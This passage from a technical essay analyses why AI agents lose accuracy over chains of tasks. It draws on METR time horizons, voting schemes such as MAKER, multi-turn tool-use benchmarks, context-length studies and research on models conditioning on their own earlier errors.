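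METR uses a logistic curve, which describes the results without assuming a particular failure process. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared that curve with several others, including the Weibull, by testing how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and the Weibull did about as well as METR's usual logistic curve. The choice of curve has little effect on the estimated horizon near 50% reliability but a large effect at high reliability. Ord points out that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, and its note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026) estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

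In METR's latest update, from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and shows that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

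### Why human time is not a count of missions

METR says its time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can handle twenty fifteen-minute missions before its chance of a perfect chain falls to half. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share out the problems and work on them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

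By this definition, a chain of twenty unrelated fifteen-minute missions is a fifteen-minute task done twenty times, while a chain in which each mission extends the previous one's code is closer to a single long task. Two chains can therefore be quite different work for an agent even if they take a human the same total time.

The difficulty of a task for a model doesn't rise evenly with the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relation between difficulty and human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. An agent that completes 90% of three-minute tasks should therefore do nearly as well on thirty-minute ones. But if it does ten separate three-minute missions in a row, which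 also add up to thirty minutes of human time, and has a 90% chance of success on each, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

A time horizon therefore can't supply the p in pⁿ. Predicting how an agent will do over a chain requires its accuracy on missions like those in the chain, preferably measured at each position.

### Correcting errors along the way

The formula also assumes that every error is final. In practice an agent may notice and repair a mistake, and even a modest ability to do so has a large effect. Suppose an agent gets 95% of missions right and later repairs half of its errors without breaking anything else. Its effective accuracy by the end of the chain is 97.5%. If success is judged only at that point, its horizon is 27 missions instead of 13.5.

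Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took correction much further with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER gave every move to a fresh call of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position.

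For each move, MAKER asks the model repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. How often does the wrong answer win? Assume the worst case, in which each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and a particular sequence of that kind has the probability

pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ

Now swap every vote in the sequence, right for wrong and wrong for right. The wrong answer wins by k instead, with the probability

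(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ × pʷ

Dividing one by the other gives (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever w is. Every way of winning for the right answer has a mirror image for the wrong one, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. The chance of an error after the vote is therefore

error = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(−k))

A model that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1 on a single vote. With a lead of three votes, the odds become 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. Over a million steps, that gives about one expected error and a 36% chance of a perfect run. With a lead of four, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the chance of a perfect run is 99%. Without voting, the same model has a horizon of 69 steps.

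Each extra vote of lead multiplies the horizon by about 99, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. A lead of k votes takes at least k calls per step. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three because gpt-4.1-mini made errors on the order of one in a thousand moves. With that lead and error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

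Voting on each step works only under fairly narrow conditions. The steps have to be tiny, and each must be solvable from a short description of the current state. If one vote covered many steps, a sample would have to get all of them right to be correct. At 99% accuracy per step, only 37% of samples would be correct for a block of 100 steps, and almost none for a block of 1,000. Somebody also has to know how to divide up the task, and in this experiment Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. Finally, the votes have to be comparable. Two calls can return the same disk move word for word, but two correct computer programs rarely match.

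The errors must also be independent, so that one wrong answer doesn't make another more likely when the model is asked again. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. In the full run they also discarded replies that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from confused reasoning. When they counted such replies, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Even with these replies discarded, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

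Many of the missions in a conversation don't meet these conditions. If a model usually misunderstands "How about Shanghai?" in the same way, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time.

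## Why a later mission is harder even after a correct start

Agents in Tencent's tests lose accuracy from one mission to the next even though no mistakes carry over from earlier missions. As a dialogue goes on, requests begin to rely on earlier messages, the type of response they call for varies, and the agent has more text to read. The reliance on earlier messages probably lowers accuracy the most. The evidence on the effect of varying response types is weak, and the effect of extra text depends largely on what the text contains.

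### Information in earlier messages

Every mission after the first leaves something out, and the appendix to *C³-Bench*, by Yu and colleagues, illustrates the three ways this happens. In one dialogue, the user asks for the weekend weather in Chicago and then writes, "It doesn't look so good. Please help me check Las Vegas again?" The second request doesn't mention the dates, so the agent must infer that the user still wants the weekend forecast.

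In another dialogue, the user sells 20 dragon helms in the online game RuneScape and then writes "Sell 10 more." The second request refers to the helms without naming them, just as "its" refers to an unnamed place in "What are its top attractions?"

The last kind of request depends on a detail from much earlier in the dialogue. For example, a user asks about wheelchair access at Howard Station in Chicago, then about other accessible stations, then about platforms at a terminal, and finally writes, "Check the train schedule there again." "There" presumably means Howard Station, but a dozen other stations have come up since.

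*Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, also by Yu and colleagues, gives accuracy for each relation, in percent:

| Model | Omitted detail | Reference | Distant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 54.17 | 57.31 | 43.58 |
| GPT-4o | 52.92 | 42.69 | 34.64 |
| Mistral-Large | 39.17 | 35.24 | 30.17 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 34.58 | 43.55 | 27.93 |
| Watt-8B | 32.92 | 40.97 | 26.26 |

Of the 15 models in the full list, 14 score lowest on missions with a distant detail. Scores on the other two relations, omitted details and references, have no consistent order, and the labels are unreliable. In *C³-Bench*, ToolACE2-8B scores 56.25% on omitted details, but the WildToolBench paper, by Yu and colleagues, reports nearly the same score for the model on references. The two names seem to have been swapped. The percentages also imply that only 179 missions have a distant detail, so o1's score on them has a standard error of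 nearly four percentage points.

Yu and colleagues report in *C³-Bench* that distant information lowers accuracy by 11.0%, most likely meaning percentage points. When the 19 models in the appendix are given only earlier requests and replies, they average 39.9% on references, 39.0% on omitted details and 30.0% on distant information, which is 9 to 10 points lower than the other two.

Part of that gap comes from a mission's position in the sequence, because most missions that depend on a distant detail come late, where scores are lower anyway. WildToolBench defines a distant detail as one that lies more than two user messages back. If every mission takes one message, only the fourth can depend on such a detail. A clarifying question adds a message, so the third can too. C³-Bench confirms that most cases occur at the third and fourth missions.

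We can make a rough correction from the published averages by assuming that all 179 distant cases are third or fourth missions. The 19 models then average 43.1% on second missions, 36.8% on third and fourth missions without a distant detail, and 30.0% on those with one. Needing a distant detail therefore lowers accuracy by about 7 points at the same positions. But accuracy also falls by about 6 points from second missions to later ones that don't need a distant detail, perhaps because some of these draw on several earlier missions at once.

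### Separating position from dependence

Accuracy drops most at the second mission, and distance can't explain that drop. The second mission is the first in which the agent has a history and has to use it.

An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the agent the same mission in three forms:

1. "What will the weather be in Las Vegas this weekend?", with nothing before it
2. the same complete question, after a correctly answered question about Chicago
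3. "How about Las Vegas?", after the same question about Chicago

Comparing the first two forms would show the effect of coming second, and comparing the last two would show the effect of depending on the first mission. To measure the effect of distance, the experimenter could keep a mission in fourth place and move the fact it needs from the third mission back to the first. Tencent's team already had some of the material, because its annotators started from complete requests and shortened them, but none of the three papers reports this comparison.

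The closest test of how position affects accuracy when tasks are independent uses maths and science problems instead of tool calls. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problem in three ways: alone, as the second turn of a chat that began with an unrelated problem, and after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The table shows the percentage of 400 olympiad-level maths problems answered correctly.

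| Model | Alone | Second turn | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 82.5 | 80.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 72.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.0 |

These models score 3.2 points lower on average when a task comes second, and 4.4 points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions. Several of the individual drops are small enough to be noise. In WildToolBench, the average drop at the second mission is 14 points. The tasks and models differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, but the contrast suggests that position alone causes less than half of the WildToolBench drop.

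A comparison in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It covers eight models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on code, database, action and maths tasks. Spreading the details of a task over several messages lowered mean accuracy by 36.3 points compared with stating everything at once. Adding a neutral clarification, which changed neither the task nor the right answer, lowered it by a further 4.4 points. Having to assemble the request thus reduced accuracy about eight times as much as an extra exchange did. However, these messages were pieces of one task, and a chain of missions usually spreads out less of the information the agent needs. The loss also varies by domain. On code, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition.

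*TurnFlow* (2026) describes a rescue test that takes dialogues a model consistently fails and puts all the user's facts, constraints and the final question into a single prompt. The model then succeeds on many of them, and it mostly stays correct on dialogues it already handled. This shows that the tasks themselves were feasible. The test doesn't isolate the effect of dependence, because the single prompt also removes the model's own earlier replies, which may have committed it to a bad plan.

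### Changes in the type of response

The second possible cause is that a dialogue calls for a tool, then a question, then a plain reply. Yu and colleagues measure this in *C³-Bench* with the policy transition frequency, which counts how often neighbouring missions differ in type. For a chain of n missions,

PTF = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ₋₁

where dᵢ is 1 if missions i and i + 1 are of different types and 0 if they are the same.

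In the worked example, a user edits a map. The user first asks for a shaded area, which takes one tool call, and then for markers at two points, which takes several. The third request, "Mark one more for me", gives no coordinates, so the agent has to ask for them. Finally, the user wants to add the map to other software, which no available tool can do, so the agent should reply without calling one. Each mission differs in type from the one before, so the frequency of changes is 3, the maximum for four missions. It would be 0 if all four missions each needed a single tool.

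The abstract-level finding in *C³-Bench* is that the frequency of switching influences 68% of models. This doesn't mean that 68% of models become less accurate when types change. For each model, Yu and colleagues compared results when the earlier tool calls were hidden with results when they were shown. They counted the missions that went from right to wrong (RW) and from wrong to right (WR) once the calls appeared, and calculated

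index = (RW / WR) / A

where A is the share of missions that were right both times. They call a model sensitive if this index rises with the number of type changes. All but six models did so, and 13 out of 19 is 68%.

This evidence is weak because Yu and colleagues judged sensitivity from a chart, without a stated threshold or a statistical test. They divide by A to correct for harder groups of missions, but they don't check that this corrects by the right amount. For example, if two groups each have ten missions flip in each direction, the index is 2 for the group where A is 50% and 2.5 for the group where A is 40%. A model can also count as sensitive while its accuracy improves overall, since the index is based on a ratio of gains and losses.

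More directly, WildToolBench finds that accuracy falls by up to 30% as type changes accumulate. Yu and colleagues concede that the missions in these dialogues are inherently harder. Position also affects the comparison, because only a fourth mission can have three changes before it. If the dialogues cover every sequence of types equally, about three quarters of the later missions with no changes before them are second missions. The average accuracies at each position would then produce a fall from about 47% with no changes to 37% with three, even if switching had no effect. If the count includes first missions, which can't have changes before them, the fall would be about 20 points.

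A fairer test would keep the final mission fixed and change the type of one earlier mission. The comparison between hidden and shown tool calls comes closer to this, because only the visible history differs. Showing Watt-8B the earlier tool calls raised its accuracy on single-tool missions from 41.0% to 61.7%, but lowered its accuracy on plain replies from 92.2% to 78.1%. The model apparently became more likely to call a tool, whether or not the mission needed one.

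General models didn't show this pattern. All nine in the appendix improved on plain replies when the tool calls were visible, while eight of the ten specialised models got worse. Training that concentrates on tool calls may make a model more likely to repeat the kind of response already in its context. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found a related tendency across 18 models, which called tools more often in conversations of 13 or more turns than in those of 7 or fewer. Earlier missions of one type therefore seem to affect how some models handle later missions of another type, but nobody has shown how much of the decline over four missions this causes.

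### Extra text that helps

A longer context does not in itself lower scores on later missions. In *C³-Bench*, all 19 models had a higher average score on missions two to four when the context included the earlier tool calls and their results. Watt-8B rose from 35.03% to 40.62%, and Hammer2.1-3B from 27.99% to 39.58%.

The gains were largest where the agent could adapt a previous call. On average, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on missions with an omitted detail, but by only about 4 points on those with a reference or a distant detail. To answer "How about Las Vegas?", an agent that can see the call for Chicago's weather only has to change the city. If it sees only the final reply, it has to choose the tool and fill in the dates again.

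When the calls were visible, Hammer2.1-3B even scored higher on second missions (46.5%) than on first ones (34.8%). With the calls hidden, it scored 28.9% on second missions. *CONFETTI* (2025), another test of tool calls in conversation, similarly reports that some models did well in long conversations, and suggests that the correct history may have given them worked examples. This benefit may be smaller in real use, where the history contains the agent's own mistakes.

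### Length with the content held fixed

These gains come from useful text, so they don't settle what irrelevant text does. Controlled studies give conflicting answers.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. They lengthened the input while keeping the problem the same, and checked that the models could still retrieve everything relevant. Performance still fell by 13.9 to 85%. It also fell when the added tokens were only whitespace, and when the researchers masked them, which stopped the model from reading them but kept the relevant text just as far apart. The loss was smaller when the model recited the relevant evidence before solving the problem.

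In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that length is responsible. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of 512 to about 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words or one repeated sentence, or consisted of similar sentences about other codes, some of which gave a different code for the river. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed at 96 to 100% up to the full length. With similar sentences in the same places, it fell to between 11 and 21%.

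Liu's explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens as it produces the next one. The weight on the evidence is

a = eˢ / (eˢ + the sum of eˢʲ over all other tokens)

where s is the evidence's score and each sʲ is the score of another token. Suppose that eˢ is 1. A thousand unrelated tokens at 0.0001 each add 0.1 to the denominator, and the evidence keeps 91% of the weight. A single rival that scores as high as the evidence adds 1 and cuts its share to 50%. In more than 126,000 trials on five small models, the measured weight explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much the models lost, while length explained 2 to 8%. Liu didn't alter the attention directly, so this is a prediction that held up, without proof of cause.

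The same study also casts doubt on masking as a test of length. At about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time when the neutral text was visible, but only about half the time when a mask hid it. Liu argues that masking leaves a long gap in the token positions, which doesn't occur in training. Whitespace isn't neutral either, since about 4,000 tokens of it lowered the same model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of ordinary filler lowered it to 57.5%.

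However, Liu's retrieval models have at most 3 billion parameters, and looking up a code is much simpler than solving a problem. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning, and the results with Shakespeare indicate that it does. The play extracts contain nothing that competes with the information in a maths problem, yet adding them lowered the scores of the five models in the table by 5.7 points on average.

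Rodionov and colleagues traced part of this loss to less checking. Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 28,771 tokens of reasoning when given a maths problem alone, and 16,415 when the problem came after the Shakespeare. In a closer analysis of Qwen3-32B, the model reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner with irrelevant text, but wrote 36% less reasoning after that point. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue. It finished within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens.

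Prompting a model to check again recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Gemma 4 31B scored 72.7% on the problems alone and 67.0% with the Shakespeare in place. A second look raised the score to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still there, and to 71.8% when the researchers removed it first. Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy much. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% less when they came as a second turn and lost just 0.9 points. In a separate test with repeated runs, the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems, so accuracy would probably fall less on a simple weather query than on a difficult calculation.

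### Earlier missions as competing text

Later missions usually add cities, stations and bookings that resemble the one the agent needs. If Liu's result carries over to larger models, this similarity should lower accuracy more than the number of tokens does. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, reports errors of this kind, in which the model picks a plausible item from a recent message over the correct one from earlier. When a user changes their mind, two versions of the request also remain in the dialogue. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, accuracy fell by 5.7 points when the user accepted a proposed change and by 7.5 when the user rejected it, even with everything in a single message.

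*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested web-browsing agents when other missions came between a request and the information it needed. The researchers split 56 tasks into two dependent parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then restaurants near "that airport". Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a set length. With nothing between the parts, o4-mini's success rate was 46.2% and GPT-4.1's was 44.4%. At 150,000 tokens, the rates were 21.2% and 2.7%.

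The researchers also moved the agent to the website where the last inserted task had ended, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Unlike in the baseline, the agent had to remember which site to return to. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right site in 72% of cases. Agents that failed this way often continued the most recent inserted task, for example by looking for restaurants on Yelp when the user wanted a map of an amusement park.

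Other agent benchmarks lengthen the context by giving the agent more material to handle. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models exceed 70% accuracy when the description of their environment takes up 8,000 tokens, but accuracy drops quickly as the description grows. Differences between models widen from about 32,000 tokens, and frontier models such as GPT-5.2 eventually score two to three times as high as open-source ones. But a longer description also contains more to search. *AgentLongBench* (2026) holds total length at 128,000 tokens and finds that GPT-4.1 scores lower on questions whose evidence is spread over more of the text. *LongFuncEval* (2025) reports lower performance with longer tool lists, longer tool results and longer conversations.

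Better record-keeping can prevent some of the decline. *Beyond Memory* (2026) tested three models on LOCA-bench with a method that keeps an explicit summary of the current state and the remaining requirements, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct them from its history. Success rates stayed broadly stable between 96,000 and 256,000 tokens, and at the longest setting they were 10.7 to 16 points higher than with the best alternative.

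## How an agent's past errors lead to new ones

When an agent continues from its own work, its past mistakes can harm later missions in two ways. First, the agent can reuse a wrong result, as when it computes each new total from a wrong earlier one. Second, mistakes in the history can make the model more likely to get a new step wrong, even one that would be easy on its own. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and they isolated it with a simple adding task. A related problem occurs in conversations when a model answers before it has all the facts and then builds on that answer.

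### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. They give the model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total alone. With values from their sample prompt, three turns look like this:

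| Turn | Word | Its number | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 |

Task accuracy is the share of runs with no error so far, which corresponds to chain success. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model makes the latest update correctly, even if it starts from a wrong total. For example, if the model replies 56 on the second turn and −8 on the third, the third turn counts as correct because 56 − 64 = −8.

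The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even with the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half the runs were still error-free by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the share would not drop below half until turn 69. Accuracy per turn also declined as the runs went on, so a constant error rate can't explain the whole result.

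Models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly, and it fell much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Some errors were only in format. Qwen3-8B, for instance, tended to write "39 + 51 = 90" where the rules allowed only the total.

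### Testing whether errors cause errors

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because it fills with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with replies of their own, a chosen share of which were wrong. They then measured turn accuracy at turn 100, so the history had the same number of turns whatever the share of wrong replies.

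Let a₁ be the accuracy on the first turn, and a₁₀₀(e) the accuracy on turn 100 when a share e of the earlier replies is wrong. The total loss then splits into two parts:

a₁ − a₁₀₀(e) = [a₁ − a₁₀₀(0)] + [a₁₀₀(0) − a₁₀₀(e)]

Sinha and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy that remains with an error-free history to context length. Errors in the history cause a further loss, an effect called self-conditioning. In their experiments, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it fell further as they added errors.

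Larger models lose less accuracy as the history gets longer, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and Sinha and colleagues report that this effect, self-conditioning, gets stronger with model size. Larger models can still carry out longer tasks overall, presumably because they make fewer errors to begin with.

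An agent's past errors may lead to new ones because language models learn to produce a likely continuation of the text they are given. This is also why a few worked examples in a prompt help a model do a task. A history full of wrong totals acts as examples too, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

These errors were planted, and a model's own errors may affect it differently. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), recording a failed move in the transcript shifted the chance of repeating it towards a fixed level, however likely the move had been before. The chance rose for moves the model would never have chosen and fell for its own likely mistakes, though much of the repetition remained. Planted errors might therefore overstate the effect of natural ones, but this result concerns repeating one particular move, so it doesn't contradict the results on running totals.

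A separate experiment shows that a wrong value can carry forward through many steps. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the records in a ledger one by one, which it did for 8,000 steps without a counting error. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. Turn accuracy would count each of those later steps as right, since the model added one correctly every time. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

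### What removes the effect

Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Sinha and colleagues repeated the turn-100 test with thinking switched on and found that accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct results, weakens their tendency to continue patterns in the context. Another is that the history leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model handles each turn more independently. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

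Asking ordinary models, in this case Gemma3, to think step by step did not stop them from getting worse as errors in the history increased. This test is harder to interpret, though, because the researchers also had to write the reasoning behind each planted reply. When the history showed only answers, the models stopped reasoning after a few turns, even though they had been told to reason.

Deleting old turns helped too. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see fewer past turns. This method suits a running total, because the latest total includes everything before it, but an agent whose context no longer contains the city's name can't answer a follow-up such as "How about traffic?" Deleting turns also shortens the context, so it's unclear from this test how much of the gain came from removing errors.

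Sinha and colleagues also prompted models to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each update. This helped the Gemma3 models in early turns, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They reasoned about the check for too long and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the process.

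Majority voting over several replies helped Gemma3-12B only marginally. Voting worked far better in the million-move puzzle of Meyerson and colleagues, where no call included a long history of errors.

Removing errors from the history can backfire when they still exist outside it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents that had saved a wrong entry in a planning grid, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They scored the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that the new model got right:

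| What the history contains | Entries right |
|---|---|
| The original record of the error | 50% |
| The original record and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The original record and a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contain the correct value, but only the truthful note shows that the grid still needs fixing. Most of the note's benefit came from the entry it named, and only someone who knows the right answer can write such a note. The two records also differ in source as well as truth, since the note comes from a user and the false record appears as the agent's own action. Still, a product that tidies an agent's history to prevent self-conditioning could hide a mistake that the agent needs to repair.

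### How many steps fit in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could look up and add within a single turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude-4 Sonnet reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5's limit would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Claude-4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900. The limits are rough, because the researchers ran frontier models only 20 to 50 times to save money. They also date from 2025, and newer models can probably go further.

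The number of steps a model can handle in one turn doesn't predict how well it will do over many turns. With the same total number of steps, Qwen3-32B did worse over many short turns than over fewer long ones. Gemma3-12B did best at either extreme and worst in between.

### Signs of self-conditioning in agents

Adding numbers is unlike an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (shopping on a simulated website) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant). In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

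These figures are weaker evidence than the turn-100 test. They are shares of failures, so they don't show how often agents fail this way overall. Sinha and colleagues also didn't rerun the tasks with the earlier mistakes removed, and an agent may repeat a search just because it can't find a better option.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) comes closer to showing a cause in agents that use small models. It measures how likely a model is to make a wrong tool call before and after that call and its failure appear in the context. The wrong call was never the model's most likely next action beforehand, but afterwards it was on a large fraction of the test items. The correct call also became more likely, since it often differs from the wrong one by a single input, but its likelihood rose less.

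Errors also cluster within a model's reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.9% on steps that follow an error and 3.1% on steps that follow a correct one. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would a few hard stretches where errors are more likely at every step. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from errors in earlier turns but not from errors in the reasoning itself.

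Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks. Real agents choose among many actions, several plans may be valid, and steps vary in difficulty. Their task accuracy also gives no credit for correcting a mistake. They present self-conditioning as a property of current models, one that further training might change.

### Committing to an answer too early

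A user who explains a problem gradually gives the model several chances to guess wrong. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by cutting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to reach 60. A simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready, then reveals at most one further fact per turn. A model that answers before it learns about the melting would say three hours. The intended answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

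Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs of each instruction. In one control, the model received all the pieces as a list in a single message, to check that the rewording wasn't to blame. These are GPT-4.1's scores on four of the tasks, in percent:

| How the instruction arrives | Code | Database queries | Tool calls | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 96.6 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
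| List of pieces, one message | 88.7 | 86.5 | 98.5 | 89.7 |
| One piece at a time | 72.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 | 70.7 |

Across all models and tasks, giving the instruction gradually lowered scores by an average of 39% relative to the original instruction, while giving it as a list kept 95% of the original performance. Scores fell in the gradual version even though the model could answer at every turn and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt.

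Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues ran each model repeatedly and compared its 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores. When GPT-4.1 received the instruction in pieces, its high score fell from 82 to 71, but its low score fell from 68 to 24. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero didn't solve the problem, because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

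Laban and colleagues identified four causes of the drop in accuracy. Models attempt a full answer too soon, rely too much on their earlier attempts, neglect the middle turns, and write long replies that add assumptions of their own. The best evidence that the earlier conversation does harm comes from a test in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper. The test adds a final message that tells the model its earlier solutions were wrong and lists all the pieces of the task again. This message raised GPT-4o's average over four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but the model scored 90.9% when the same list opened a fresh conversation. The 14-point gap must therefore come from the earlier conversation. Length alone is an unlikely cause, because most of these conversations fit within 8,000 tokens.

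Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the adding task, but it didn't help here. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. The difference may be that a model adding numbers has everything it needs at each turn and can recalculate the total. Reasoning can't supply a fact the user hasn't mentioned yet. These two models also wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions.

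The 39% loss is not a reliable forecast for chains of missions, because each new fact in these conversations can change the whole answer, whereas each mission in a chain has its own answer. When Laban and colleagues had models translate a document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse than when they were given the whole text at once. A request like "How about Shanghai?" falls between these cases, because it depends on an earlier message but doesn't require the agent to revise its earlier answer.

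### Replies and newer tests

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the drop in performance on miscommunication instead of unreliable models. They argue that a model guesses what a typical user would want and, because the simulated user never objects, takes the user's next message as approval. They conclude that larger models or better training alone can't solve the problem. In support, they say that performance falls by a nearly constant 60% across models, but in the results of Laban and colleagues, models kept about 60% of their performance.

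Their account fits the early turns better than the last one. By the last turn the user has supplied every fact, yet GPT-4o still fell short after a message told it that its earlier solutions were wrong. Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction. But the answering model then received only that instruction, not its earlier wrong answers, so the improvement fits both explanations.

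The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

The loss also varies between systems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that retrieve documents before answering. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question became a set of clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model performed nearly as well over several turns as in one.

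Training can also reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short, regularly updated memory instead of rereading the growing conversation. They trained only on school maths problems cut into pieces, but accuracy also improved on harder maths and on questions about long documents. These models beat models trained on full conversations, even when both could see the whole history.

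## What happens when each mission builds on the agent's own work

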